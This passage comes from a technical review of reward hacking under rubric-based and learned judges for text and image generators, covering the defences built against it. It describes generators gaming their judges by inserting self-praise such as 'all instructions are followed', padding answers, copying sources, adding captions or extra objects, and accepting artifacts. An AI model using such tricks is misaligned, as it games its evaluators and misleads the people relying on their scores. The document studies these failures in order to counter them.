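| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Plus fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Plus new criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Plus new criteria from pairs (starting model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Plus new criteria from pairs (previous step) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

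Comparing pairs of answers worked better than reading single answers, but the large gains on AlpacaEval nearly disappeared after adjusting for length. The human-written rubric raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points but left the length-adjusted win rate almost unchanged. A fixed list of general requirements, used for every prompt, achieved about the same length-adjusted win rate as the new criteria from the previous-step comparison.

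Rezaei and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not the training judge, to compare answers to held-out general prompts. The win rate was 62.2 percent with the human-written rubric and 68.2 percent with new criteria from the previous-step comparison. These win rates measure answer quality, so they can't show whether online criteria prevented false credit, delayed it or only made it rarer.

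*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses changing rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric for each prompt from search results. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the generator's answers and the material retrieved for them, then writes positive criteria for newly discovered strengths and negative criteria for faults the answers share. One such fault is copying retrieved text word for word, which makes the citations match their sources very closely. A negative criterion can penalize this copying after it appears.

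The list would otherwise grow without limit, so the program removes any criterion on which all the answers to a prompt score the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only those with the highest. With eight answers and yes-or-no verdicts, a criterion that four answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, one that a single answer meets has 0.33, and one that all or none meet has 0. Removing a criterion with a standard deviation of 0 loses no training signal at that step, because GRPO learns only from differences between the answers' scores. But if every answer to a prompt stops copying, the program can delete the criterion against copying, and GPT-4.1 would have to write it again if copying returned.

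A large spread in scores also doesn't prove that a criterion is useful, since scores may differ because only some answers fool the judge. Yang and colleagues tested a version of POW3R, a method that gives such criteria more weight. Its late gold score in medicine was 27.0, slightly below the 28.2 for ordinary training. The difference is too small to be conclusive, but the result is no evidence that favoring these criteria protects against hacking.

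With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, DR Tulu's average over three benchmarks was up to 2 points higher with the changing rubrics than with the initial search-based rubrics alone, and the gap widened during training. The benchmarks also use rubrics and, like the results of Rezaei and colleagues, measure final quality. When Qwen3-8B replaced both OpenAI models, as judge and rubric writer, 1,000 steps of training still raised the average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the OpenAI models. The method can therefore improve benchmark scores without a rubric writer much stronger than the generator.

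### Criteria against known tricks

A developer who has seen a trick can add a criterion against it to every rubric. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues noticed early in their experiments that the generator was adding remarks that could mislead the judge, such as "all instructions are followed". They added two questions to the rubric for every prompt, asking whether the answer is free of strange artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and whether it is complete, with no cut-off final sentence.

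A judge can find self-praise in a single passage, so the first question is easier to apply than most absence criteria. It is also more effective under the strict reward in this study, which is zero unless the answer meets every criterion. Under a weighted sum with ten ordinary criteria and one against self-praise, all equally weighted, a self-praising answer loses 1/11 of the reward. If the praise leads the judge to wrongly mark two other criteria as met, it still raises the total. Under the strict rule, praise can raise the reward only if the judge also fails to notice it.

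He, Li and colleagues state that the two criteria "fully address" the problem in their experiments. Their evidence is qualitative. The generator tended to produce artifacts or overlong answers again when they removed the criteria, but they give no rates with or without them.

They also fine-tuned the judge, Llama 4 Maverick, on human verdicts and explanations, and then trained it by reinforcement learning to match human verdicts. Its agreement with people, measured by F1 score (where 1 is perfect), rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. They found the fine-tuned judge harder to exploit than the original, though they again based this on reading examples. The better judge may explain part of the two new criteria's success.

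### Why errors among the best outputs matter most

The other methods revise the rubric before training. To decide which revisions are worth making, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Chasing the Tail* which of a judge's errors do the most damage. Under the KL penalty formula, training weights each output by exp(score/β), so the outputs the judge scores highest dominate the result.

Their theorem makes two simplifying assumptions. True quality among the starting model's outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the judge's scores have the same distribution but may put the outputs in the wrong order. Let q(u) be the true quality of the outputs that the judge scores at u. The average true quality after training is then

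∫₀¹ q(u) exp(u/β) du / [β (exp(1/β) − 1)]

The divergence from the starting model depends only on β, so judges can be compared at the same divergence. The table shows the formula's results for a perfect judge and for two judges that each rank half the outputs in reverse order. The average before training is 0.50.

| β | Correct ranking | Best half in reverse order | Worst half in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
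| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

As the penalty weakens, errors among the worst outputs stop mattering, because the trained generator rarely produces them. Errors among the best outputs produce the familiar rise and fall in actual quality. The theorem assumes that equally good outputs get equal scores, so it leaves out the important case of a judge that gives a bonus for self-praise.

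Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a rubric has to separate excellent answers from merely good ones. The starting model rarely writes either kind, so they collect answers from stronger models. They take the two that score highest under the current rubric, have GPT-4.1 revise the rubric to tell them apart, and repeat. In one medical example, two answers that diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes both scored 18 out of 20. The additions to the rubric included a requirement for urgent imaging, and the answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

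GPT-4.1-mini judged Qwen3-8B-Base's answers during training, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the model. In medicine, the trained model won 21.7 percent of comparisons with the initial rubrics, 26.5 percent after one revision based on a pair of strong answers, and 34.4 percent after four revisions based on strong and varied answers. HealthBench scores rose from 30.0 to 35.1. GPT-4.1 also revised the rubrics, a deliberate choice that removes disagreement between the reviser and the judge of the comparisons, so the HealthBench result is more independent than the win rates.

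In longer runs, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and fell quickly with the initial rubrics, but began to decline much later with repeatedly revised ones. The revisions delayed hacking but did not prevent it, as one would expect given the rubrics' accuracy. The initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40.3 percent of pairs of answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B, and the revised ones on 47.9 percent, with ties counted as errors. On pairs from the weaker base model, the figures were 66.2 and 69.8 percent. Even after revision, the rubrics were less accurate on the stronger model's answers, which matter most according to the theorem.

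### Attacking the rubric before training

Separating excellent answers from good ones does not reveal bad answers that also score highly. By the same formula, these do more harm than overrated good answers, because their quality is very low and the exponential weight is greatest at high scores. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for such answers directly.

Their method, RubricArmor, has one language model play several roles. As the attacker, it writes an answer meant to meet every criterion but fail the task, and it names the defect. A separate judge checks that the answer gets full marks. The model then acts as a quality reviewer, without seeing the rubric, and checks that the defect exists and does serious harm. If both checks succeed, the model revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision if the faulty answer no longer gets full marks and a final review finds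 that the other valid criteria have been kept. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

One faulty answer to a question about the capital of France named Paris but placed it in Asia. It received full marks because the original rubric required only the city's name. Most revisions seem to sharpen existing criteria rather than add new ones. In one set of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

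Yang, Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the rubrics ranked pairs of answers correctly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applied them. Average accuracy over nine test sets was 70.1 percent for rubrics written directly from the prompt, 74.0 percent for the *Chasing the Tail* method, and 77.1 percent for RubricArmor. Accuracy fell to 71.7 percent when RubricArmor's attacker described possible defects but wrote no faulty answer, and to 72.8 percent when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect. The method therefore needs answers that fail the task, and a model's general criticism of its own rubric adds much less.

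They then trained three generators on 2,000 prompts, again with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. GPT-4.1 evaluated the results on three general benchmarks, and RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RubricArmor scored slightly below *Chasing the Tail* on AlpacaEval (39.6 against 40.0 percent) but above it when scores were adjusted for length (33.6 against 31.9). The researchers call this "indirect evidence" of less hacking, because padding is a common exploit.

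That description is fair, because they report no gold score over the course of training and the runs were short. With 128 prompts per batch and three passes through the data, each generator received only about 47 updates. The medical run without dropout reached its peak gold score near step 240. Step sizes differ between studies, but 47 updates may be too few for hacking to develop. The results show that the repaired rubrics rank answers better, but not whether a generator would eventually exploit them.

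### Can a list of tricks be complete?

People usually add a criterion against a trick to the rubric only after someone has seen the trick. Yang, Zhang and colleagues object that online criteria respond only to behavior the generator has already shown. Detectors of known faults in generated images have the same limitation.

A criterion added after a trick appears can still help. If developers add it while only a few answers use the trick, training can discourage the trick before it spreads. If they notice later, they can return to an earlier version of the generator and train again with the extra criterion, which takes some computing time. Many tricks also recur, so developers can use a list of tricks from one project to protect the next. Self-praise, for example, has appeared in several separate projects with different generators and judges.

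The harder problem is noticing the trick. Online elicitation finds differences between two answers, so it may miss a habit that both share. If the comparison model is the generator from the previous step, a habit that grows slowly looks almost the same in both answers. The starting model is a better comparison for catching such habits, although the two choices gave similar benchmark results. Even when a trick is known, a criterion against it is useless if the judge can't apply it, as with the invented rules that Liu and colleagues' gold judge kept accepting.

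Attacking the rubric in advance avoids waiting for the generator to exploit it, but the results depend on which tricks the attacker can generate and which defects the quality reviewer can detect. RubricArmor's attacker also retains only its earlier attempts on the same prompt, while a generator carries a successful trick from one prompt to the next. The main advantage of random omission over the other methods is that it doesn't require detecting any trick. But it can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions, and a trick that satisfies most of the criteria earns nearly the same reward whichever ones are omitted.

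## Image generators and their judges

An image judge has to compare a picture with a written request, so it can make mistakes that a text judge can't. It may miscount objects, overlook a missing one, or accept a written word in place of the thing the word names. Image generators learn to exploit such mistakes. Developers have responded with many of the remedies they use for text, including checklists, criteria that penalize known faults, and vetoes.

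### How a score trains an image generator

A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture remains. A *flow model* works similarly, predicting at each step the direction from the noise towards a finished picture. Training either kind on a judge's score is awkward because it is hard to compute how likely the model was to produce the finished picture.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. The next picture is drawn from a bell curve centered on the model's prediction, which depends on the prompt and the current noisy picture, so the probability of a single step is easy to compute. Training then makes every step that led to a high-scoring picture more probable. GRPO for images does the same, giving all the steps of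 one picture the same advantage.

A newer method, DiffusionNFT, ignores the steps the generator took. It adds noise to finished pictures and retrains the model on them, giving each picture a weight r between 0 and 1 that depends on how it scored against other pictures for the same prompt. With the usual settings, the prediction that minimizes the training loss for one noisy picture is

new prediction = old prediction + (2r − 1) × (target − old prediction)

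where the target is the prediction that leads back to that picture. A picture with an average score has an r of 0.5 and changes nothing. An r of 0.6 moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards the picture, and an r of 0.4 moves it equally far away. As with a single score for text, neither method identifies which part of a picture earned the reward.

### What image judges see and miss

| Kind of judge | What it scores | What it tends to miss |
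|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | General visual appeal | The prompt, which it never receives |
| Preference model | Which of two pictures people would choose | Missing objects, wrong counts and positions |
| Text reader | Whether the requested words are legible | Everything except the lettering |
| Object detector | Whether the requested objects are present | Distorted shapes and poor style |
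| Question-answering judge | Whether the picture meets stated requirements | Faults and additions that no question covers |

Black and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings, in which the highest-rated pictures were mostly artworks. To judge how well pictures matched their prompts, they used LLaVA, a *vision-language model* (a language model that can also read images). LLaVA described each picture in words, and a program scored how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered. When a prompt asked for six turtles, the generator drew eight and wrote "sixx ttutttas" above them. Because the program compared only the description with the prompt, adding a caption to the picture could raise the score even when the number of turtles was wrong.

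Text readers can be exploited in the opposite way, because they score only the text in a picture. For example, He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to produce legible lettering. After 600 steps, they checked its pictures with HPSv3, a preference model they had not used in training, and measured how much pictures for the same prompt differed.

| Training | Lettering accuracy | HPSv3 score | Variety |
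|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| KL penalty on every picture | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO (KL penalty on suspicious pictures only) | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO finds suspicious pictures by comparing different judges' scores. If a picture beats 95 percent of its batch on lettering but only 20 and 30 percent on two other judges' scores, its suspicion score is 0.95 minus the average of the other two, 0.25, which gives 0.70. GARDO penalizes only the roughly 10 percent of pictures with the highest suspicion scores. It also resets the reference model from time to time and gives extra credit to good pictures that differ from the rest. The method kept almost all of the gain in lettering without lowering the HPSv3 score. It was less successful with an object detector as the reward. The detector's score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 with or without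 GARDO, but HPSv3 still fell from 9.70 to 9.27 with it, compared with 6.73 without it.

Preference models evaluate the whole image but can reward attractive additions. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt described only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person, and HPSv3 gave the image a high score.

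Improving the match with the prompt can also reduce visual appeal. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to raise its score from CLIP, an older model that measures how well a picture fits a text. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3 percent, while the scores from two preference models had fallen by 2.8 and 4.4 percent. Ba and colleagues recommend counting the pictures that improve under every judge, because a rise in average scores can hide such conflicts. Even with their own training method, only 17.1 percent of pictures improved under all four judges.

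### A fault that every judge missed

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for failures common to different kinds of reward. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds a picture from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise, with four rewards: a preference model (HPS), an object detector, a model that judges how well the picture matches the prompt, and a combination of the first two. Training with HPS produced oversaturated colours, while the detector and the matching model led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. All four rewards produced *artifacts*, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

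To find out why, Hong and colleagues tested the judges on 202 pairs of pictures. Each pair had two pictures for the same prompt, one with artifacts and one without. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53 percent of pairs, about as often as chance, and an aesthetic predictor did so in only 42 percent. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. A generator could therefore earn high scores from any of these judges, or from several combined, even when its pictures had artifacts.

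Their remedy, ArtifactReward, uses a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer one yes-or-no question, whether the picture contains unintended artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A program refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward gave the clean picture the higher reward in 80 percent of the pairs.

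Adding this one narrow question to HPS during training raised the small Janus-Pro's realism, as graded by GPT-4o, from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The larger version's realism rose from 0.47 to 0.66. The question therefore corrected a fault that several broader judges had missed, with a small loss in aesthetic quality.

GPT-4o's grades only partly support the claim that reward hacking was universal. The small generator became more realistic under every reward, even without ArtifactReward. The larger one became less realistic under HPS (0.55 before training, 0.47 after) and under the detector, but more realistic under the other two rewards. The artifacts were a weakness, but they did not always outweigh the improvements.

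### Turning a prompt into linked questions

Question-based scoring gives the judge one requirement at a time. *RubricRL* (2025) used it as a training reward, with separate visual criteria for each prompt, such as counts, attributes and lettering. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions and also records which ones depend on others. If the picture fails a question, the program marks every question that depends on it as failed, without asking the judge.

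Suppose the prompt asks for a red bird on a blue mailbox, and the generator draws a red mailbox with no bird.

| Question | Depends on | Separate questions | Linked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a bird? | – | no | no |
| 2. Is there a mailbox? | – | yes | yes |
| 3. Is the bird red? | 1 | yes (mistaken) | no (not asked) |
| 4. Is the mailbox blue? | 2 | no | no |
| 5. Is the bird on the mailbox? | 1, 2 | no | no (not asked) |
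| **Score** | | 2/5 | 1/5 |

The links stop the judge from crediting the missing bird with the mailbox's colour. Lv and colleagues' GEAR handles dependent criteria in text similarly, but usually removes only part of the credit. The links also increase the penalty for omitting an object. An image that leaves out an object with five dependent questions loses six points, so training strongly rewards the generator for making every requested object easy to recognize.

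Ban and colleagues tested judges on 1,810 questions about 100 pictures. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human answers 93.0 percent of the time and the open model Qwen3.5-27B 91.9 percent. Asking all the questions in one call was slightly more accurate than asking them separately. The pictures came from an ordinary generator, so these figures don't show how accurate the judges would be on pictures from a generator trained to exploit them.

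On 310 difficult prompts, the checklist ranked commercial generators differently from Arena, a website where people vote between pictures from two unnamed models. Recraft V4 ranked fourth of eleven systems on the checklist but 29th on Arena. Voters evidently forgive some missing details when they choose the better picture.

The two kinds of judgment also conflicted in training. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone raised its HPSv3 score by 33 percent but lowered its checklist score by about 14 percent. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 8 percent but did not improve the preference scores. Another generator, FLUX.1-dev, improved on both scores when trained on both the checklist and a preference model.

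### Preference, checklist and constraints

The most detailed test of such combinations is by Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Their main generator was FLUX.2-dev, an open flow model with 32 billion parameters, which they trained with DiffusionNFT on 10,000 prompts from Arena users. They combined three rewards:

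- a *preference reward*, either from PickScore, an existing model, or from a new one they trained on about 5 million Arena votes
- a *faithfulness checklist* of linked questions, averaging 18 per prompt, about what the picture should contain
- *constraints*, which are absence criteria asking whether the picture avoids things the user would not want, such as extra objects or a change of style

Qwen3.6-27B answered the checklist and constraint questions. A language model also sorted the prompts by how much freedom they leave the generator. About 31 percent were *strict*, such as a request for a spaceship seen from above with no background. A prompt such as "cat in red moccasins" is *open*, because the generator can invent the setting. In the main version, constraints affected the reward only for strict prompts. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand, and 89.5 percent of their decisions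 about whether a prompt was strict matched the model's.

Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each trained generator's pictures with the untrained generator's on 1,000 other prompts, judging every pair in both orders. GPT-5.4 repeated the comparisons. The table gives the trained generator's win rate in percent, where 50 means no improvement.

| Reward | Gemini: Arena model | Gemini: PickScore | GPT-5.4: Arena model | GPT-5.4: PickScore |
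|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| Checklist only | 36.6 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Preference and checklist | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| Plus constraints on all prompts | 60.5 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 49.9 |
| Plus constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |

The column headings show the judge used for evaluation and the preference model used in training. The checklist-only run used no preference model, so its figures are the same in columns that differ only in that model.

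When the generator was trained on preference alone, the reward kept rising, but the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse. The generator lost to its untrained version on faithfulness, by a margin that grew as training went on. This pattern is the familiar sign of reward hacking under a holistic judge. Training on the checklist alone gave much worse results, with pictures that had washed-out detail and lacked the requested style or scenery. The checklist's questions largely left out visual quality, so the decomposed judgment was not an adequate reward by itself.

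Training on both preference and the checklist gave a clear improvement, but the checklist introduced its own problem. One prompt called for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator trained on both rewards also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A solid horse makes it easier for a judge to mark toys as present, much as padding a text answer can satisfy more of the criteria that check whether something is present.

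Constraints discourage such additions, but applying them to every prompt made the generator remove harmless background detail, in one case leaving a flat white field. Applying the constraints only to strict prompts raised the Gemini win rate from 60.5 to 64.2 percent with the Arena preference model and from 52.0 to 58.1 percent with PickScore.

The size of the benefit from adding constraints to preference and the checklist is less certain. The table shows gains of 5.3 and 7.4 points in two columns, but only 0.4 in the other two. (Ban and colleagues' text reports gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points under Gemini, but their table gives 5.3 and 0.4.) On 791 prompts from an outside benchmark, the win rate was 55.6 percent without constraints and 56.3 percent with them. Gemini models also wrote the checklists and constraints and classified the prompts, so GPT-5.4 is the more independent evaluator.

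Results also improved when the holistic judge, a preference model, was trained on more votes. With the same checklist and constraints, the Gemini win rate was 53.7 percent with about 10,000 votes, 60.7 percent with 100,000, and 64.2 percent with the full set.

### Vetoes against known faults

Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of their best generator and found two recurring faults. The generator added unrequested garbled text, and it turned illustrations into realistic photographs. For example, a prompt that named a storybook illustrator's style produced a photorealistic picture.

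They wrote a detector for each fault. The text detector examines one picture. The style detector compares the picture with one from the untrained generator, because style drift is hard to judge from a single picture. The style detector applies only if the prompt calls for a style other than photography.

The detectors' verdicts enter the reward as a *one-sided veto*. The program first converts each reward to a standard scale by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If z is the preference reward on that scale, the amount that counts is

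z − v × max(z, 0)

where v is 1 if any applicable detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A faulty picture therefore loses its preference reward if that reward is above average, and keeps it if it is below. The program then adds the checklist and constraint rewards with equal weights. The table applies this to three invented pictures for a prompt that asks for a flat cartoon of a fox and nothing else.

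| Picture | Preference | Checklist | Constraints | Total without veto | Total with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cartoon fox | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Striking photorealistic fox | +1.8 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Dull photorealistic fox | −0.9 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The veto makes training favour the cartoon instead of the striking photorealistic fox. It is milder than a veto that cancels the whole reward, because the faulty picture keeps its checklist reward and a false alarm removes at most the preference reward.

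The generator can't raise its score by learning to pass the detectors' checks, because avoiding a fault adds no reward. Ban and colleagues tested this choice by instead adding the detectors' verdicts to the total as another reward. With the Arena preference model, the Gemini win rate was 52.6 percent with added rewards and 63.5 percent with vetoes. With PickScore, the rates were 41.9 and 57.1 percent.

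Part of the difference may come from the scaling. Suppose a tenth of the pictures in a batch have a fault, and the program standardizes the detectors' verdicts like the other rewards. Each clean picture then gets +0.33 and each faulty one gets −3. That gap would outweigh most differences in preference or faithfulness, so a false alarm would do far more harm than under the veto.

The generator trained with vetoes had slightly lower Gemini win rates than the one trained without detectors (63.5 against 64.2 percent with one preference model, and 57.1 against 58.1 percent with the other). But a larger share of its wins came from faithfulness (16 percent against 9) and clean lettering (9 percent against 3). This suggests the text detector had some effect, but overall win rates don't measure how often either fault still occurred.

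Ban and colleagues used these differences by averaging the parameter changes from the two training runs. The combined generator reached 66.0 percent with the Arena model and 62.6 percent with PickScore, and also did best on the outside prompts, at 60.1 percent. Averaging two saved versions of the veto run gave only 64.4 and 56.1 percent, so the benefit seems to come from combining different rewards.

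### Human votes and a second generator

People's votes on Arena are stronger evidence than the verdicts of Gemini and GPT-5.4. The voters did not know which generator had made each picture. Untrained FLUX.2-dev scored 1,133 on Arena, the version trained with constraints but no vetoes scored 1,190, and the averaged version scored 1,202. The averaged version's 69-point lead over the untrained model corresponds to winning about 60 percent of direct comparisons. Each score has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the gain over the untrained model is clear, but the difference between the two trained versions is not.

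These votes show that people prefer the results of the whole method, but not which part of it helped, because Ban and colleagues did not enter a generator trained on preference alone. The preference model had also learned from votes on the same website, and several of the researchers work for Arena, which runs the site. Voters are willing to overlook missing details, so the scores measure general appeal better than faithfulness.

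Ban and colleagues repeated the experiment with Ideogram-4, a separately developed generator with 9.3 billion parameters. They added a reward for lettering because training tended to damage it. A judge transcribed the text in each picture without seeing the prompt, so it could not fill in the expected words. The table gives win rates over untrained Ideogram-4, as measured by the Arena preference model.

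| Reward | Gemini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 26.6 | 28.5 |
| Preference and checklist | 40.1 | 57.9 |
| Plus constraints on strict prompts | 55.3 | 62.3 |

The order is the same as for FLUX.2-dev, and preference alone did much more damage. The two evaluating judges disagreed on whether preference and the checklist improved the generator at all. Ban and colleagues saw no clear hacking in the version with constraints, so they did not train one with vetoes. The version with constraints scored 1,224 on Arena, compared with 1,204 for the untrained generator, a difference that means winning about 53 percent of direct comparisons.

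These results come from one training run per setting. The researchers evaluated five saved versions from each run and reported the best, which they chose using the same 1,000 prompts they used to calculate the main win rates. The confidence intervals, about 2.5 points either way, reflect variation between prompts but not between training runs. Differences of a few points, such as the one between the versions with and without vetoes, could therefore be due to chance. The gaps between preference alone and the combined rewards are much larger and appear with both generators.

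### How preference training weakens visual reasoning

One reason to keep preference and faithfulness separate is that learning people's preferences can make a judge worse at reading pictures. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* by giving judges one picture with two captions, only one of them correct, so guessing would score 50 percent. Since the picture is the same, its beauty can't affect the choice. They compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model its developers built it from.

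| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting people's preferences | 56.6% | 66.8% |
| Same objects in a different arrangement (Winoground) | 83.4% | 66.9% |
| Attributes swapped between objects (SugarCrepe) | 95.7% | 72.1% |
| Positions of objects (WhatsUp) | 97.0% | 85.9% |
| Counting objects (CVBench) | 70.5% | 62.7% |

HPSv3 gained 10 points in predicting preferences but lost an average of 13 points on tests of visual understanding. Older judges such as PickScore did little better than chance on several of these tests.

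Su and colleagues explain the loss by separating a judge's score into two parts:

score = appeal of the picture + match between picture and caption

Preference data normally pair two pictures made for the same prompt. The pictures differ in visual appeal as well as in how well they match the prompt, so a judge can learn to predict people's choices without checking the match. If a training pair instead has one picture and two captions, the picture's appeal is the same for both, and the judge can only choose between the captions by how well they match the picture.

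The first attempts to preserve the model's visual understanding, by changing fewer of its parameters or averaging it with the original, did not work well. Another method scored each picture by the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether it is a good image of the prompt. This kept most of the visual understanding, but the judge predicted preferences about 2 points less accurately than a standard preference model.

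Adding pairs made up of one picture and two captions worked better. These pairs were about 24 percent of the training data for a judge with 2 billion parameters. The judge predicted preferences correctly 66.3 percent of the time, almost as often as HPSv3, and was much better at image understanding than the other preference models. Generators trained on it also scored an average of 5.5 percent higher on GenEval, which tests counts, colours and positions. GenEval uses an object detector, so these gains don't depend on another language model's judgments.

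These results may help explain why Ban and colleagues' combination worked. Their checklist judge was an ordinary vision-language model that had not learned from votes, so it probably kept more of its ability to read pictures than the preference model did. Better preference training could narrow the gap and reduce the need for a separate checklist, though Su and colleagues did not test that.

Other developers also divide the work between judges. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a generator trained with four judges, one each for a checklist, aesthetics, lettering and naturalness. The lettering judge penalizes any visible text when the prompt doesn't suit it, which would remove the reward for a caption like the one above the turtles. The naturalness judge checks for signs that an image is artificial, such as plastic-looking skin or overly even lighting.

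### Image judges that explain their scores

Having an image judge write out its reasoning during training takes a lot of computation. Ban and colleagues generated 1,152 pictures at each step, with an average of 18 checklist questions per prompt, so the judge could have to give about 21,000 verdicts per step. They told it to answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" without explanation. The Gemini judge that evaluated the finished generators had to reason about each criterion before answering. Ban and colleagues did not test whether a training judge that explained its answers would have been harder to exploit.

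*Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes training the judge with written explanations but leaving them out when it scores pictures. The judge can then learn from explanations without having to write one for every picture. But it also gives no reasons for its scores that a developer could check for mistakes.

Kao and colleagues derive the criteria from explanations of people's choices. A vision-language model receives a prompt, two pictures and a person's choice between them, and generates an explanation of that choice. It then turns the explanation into general rules, such as a requirement that objects have the right shape. A judge scores pictures against each rule, and a statistical model keeps the rules that best predict people's choices. The vision-language model then proposes new rules based on the pairs that the existing rules rank wrongly. The method started from only 256 pairs of pictures.

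The model is given the person's choice before explaining it, so it may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice. Testing the rules on many pairs removes those that don't predict preferences, but a rule that predicts them well can still be easy to exploit. Kao and colleagues report that generators trained with their rules did better on two benchmarks than those trained with single-score preference models. They also found that vision-language models without such rules, though able to give reasons for their judgments, could be up to 10 percent worse than trained preference models at predicting people's choices.
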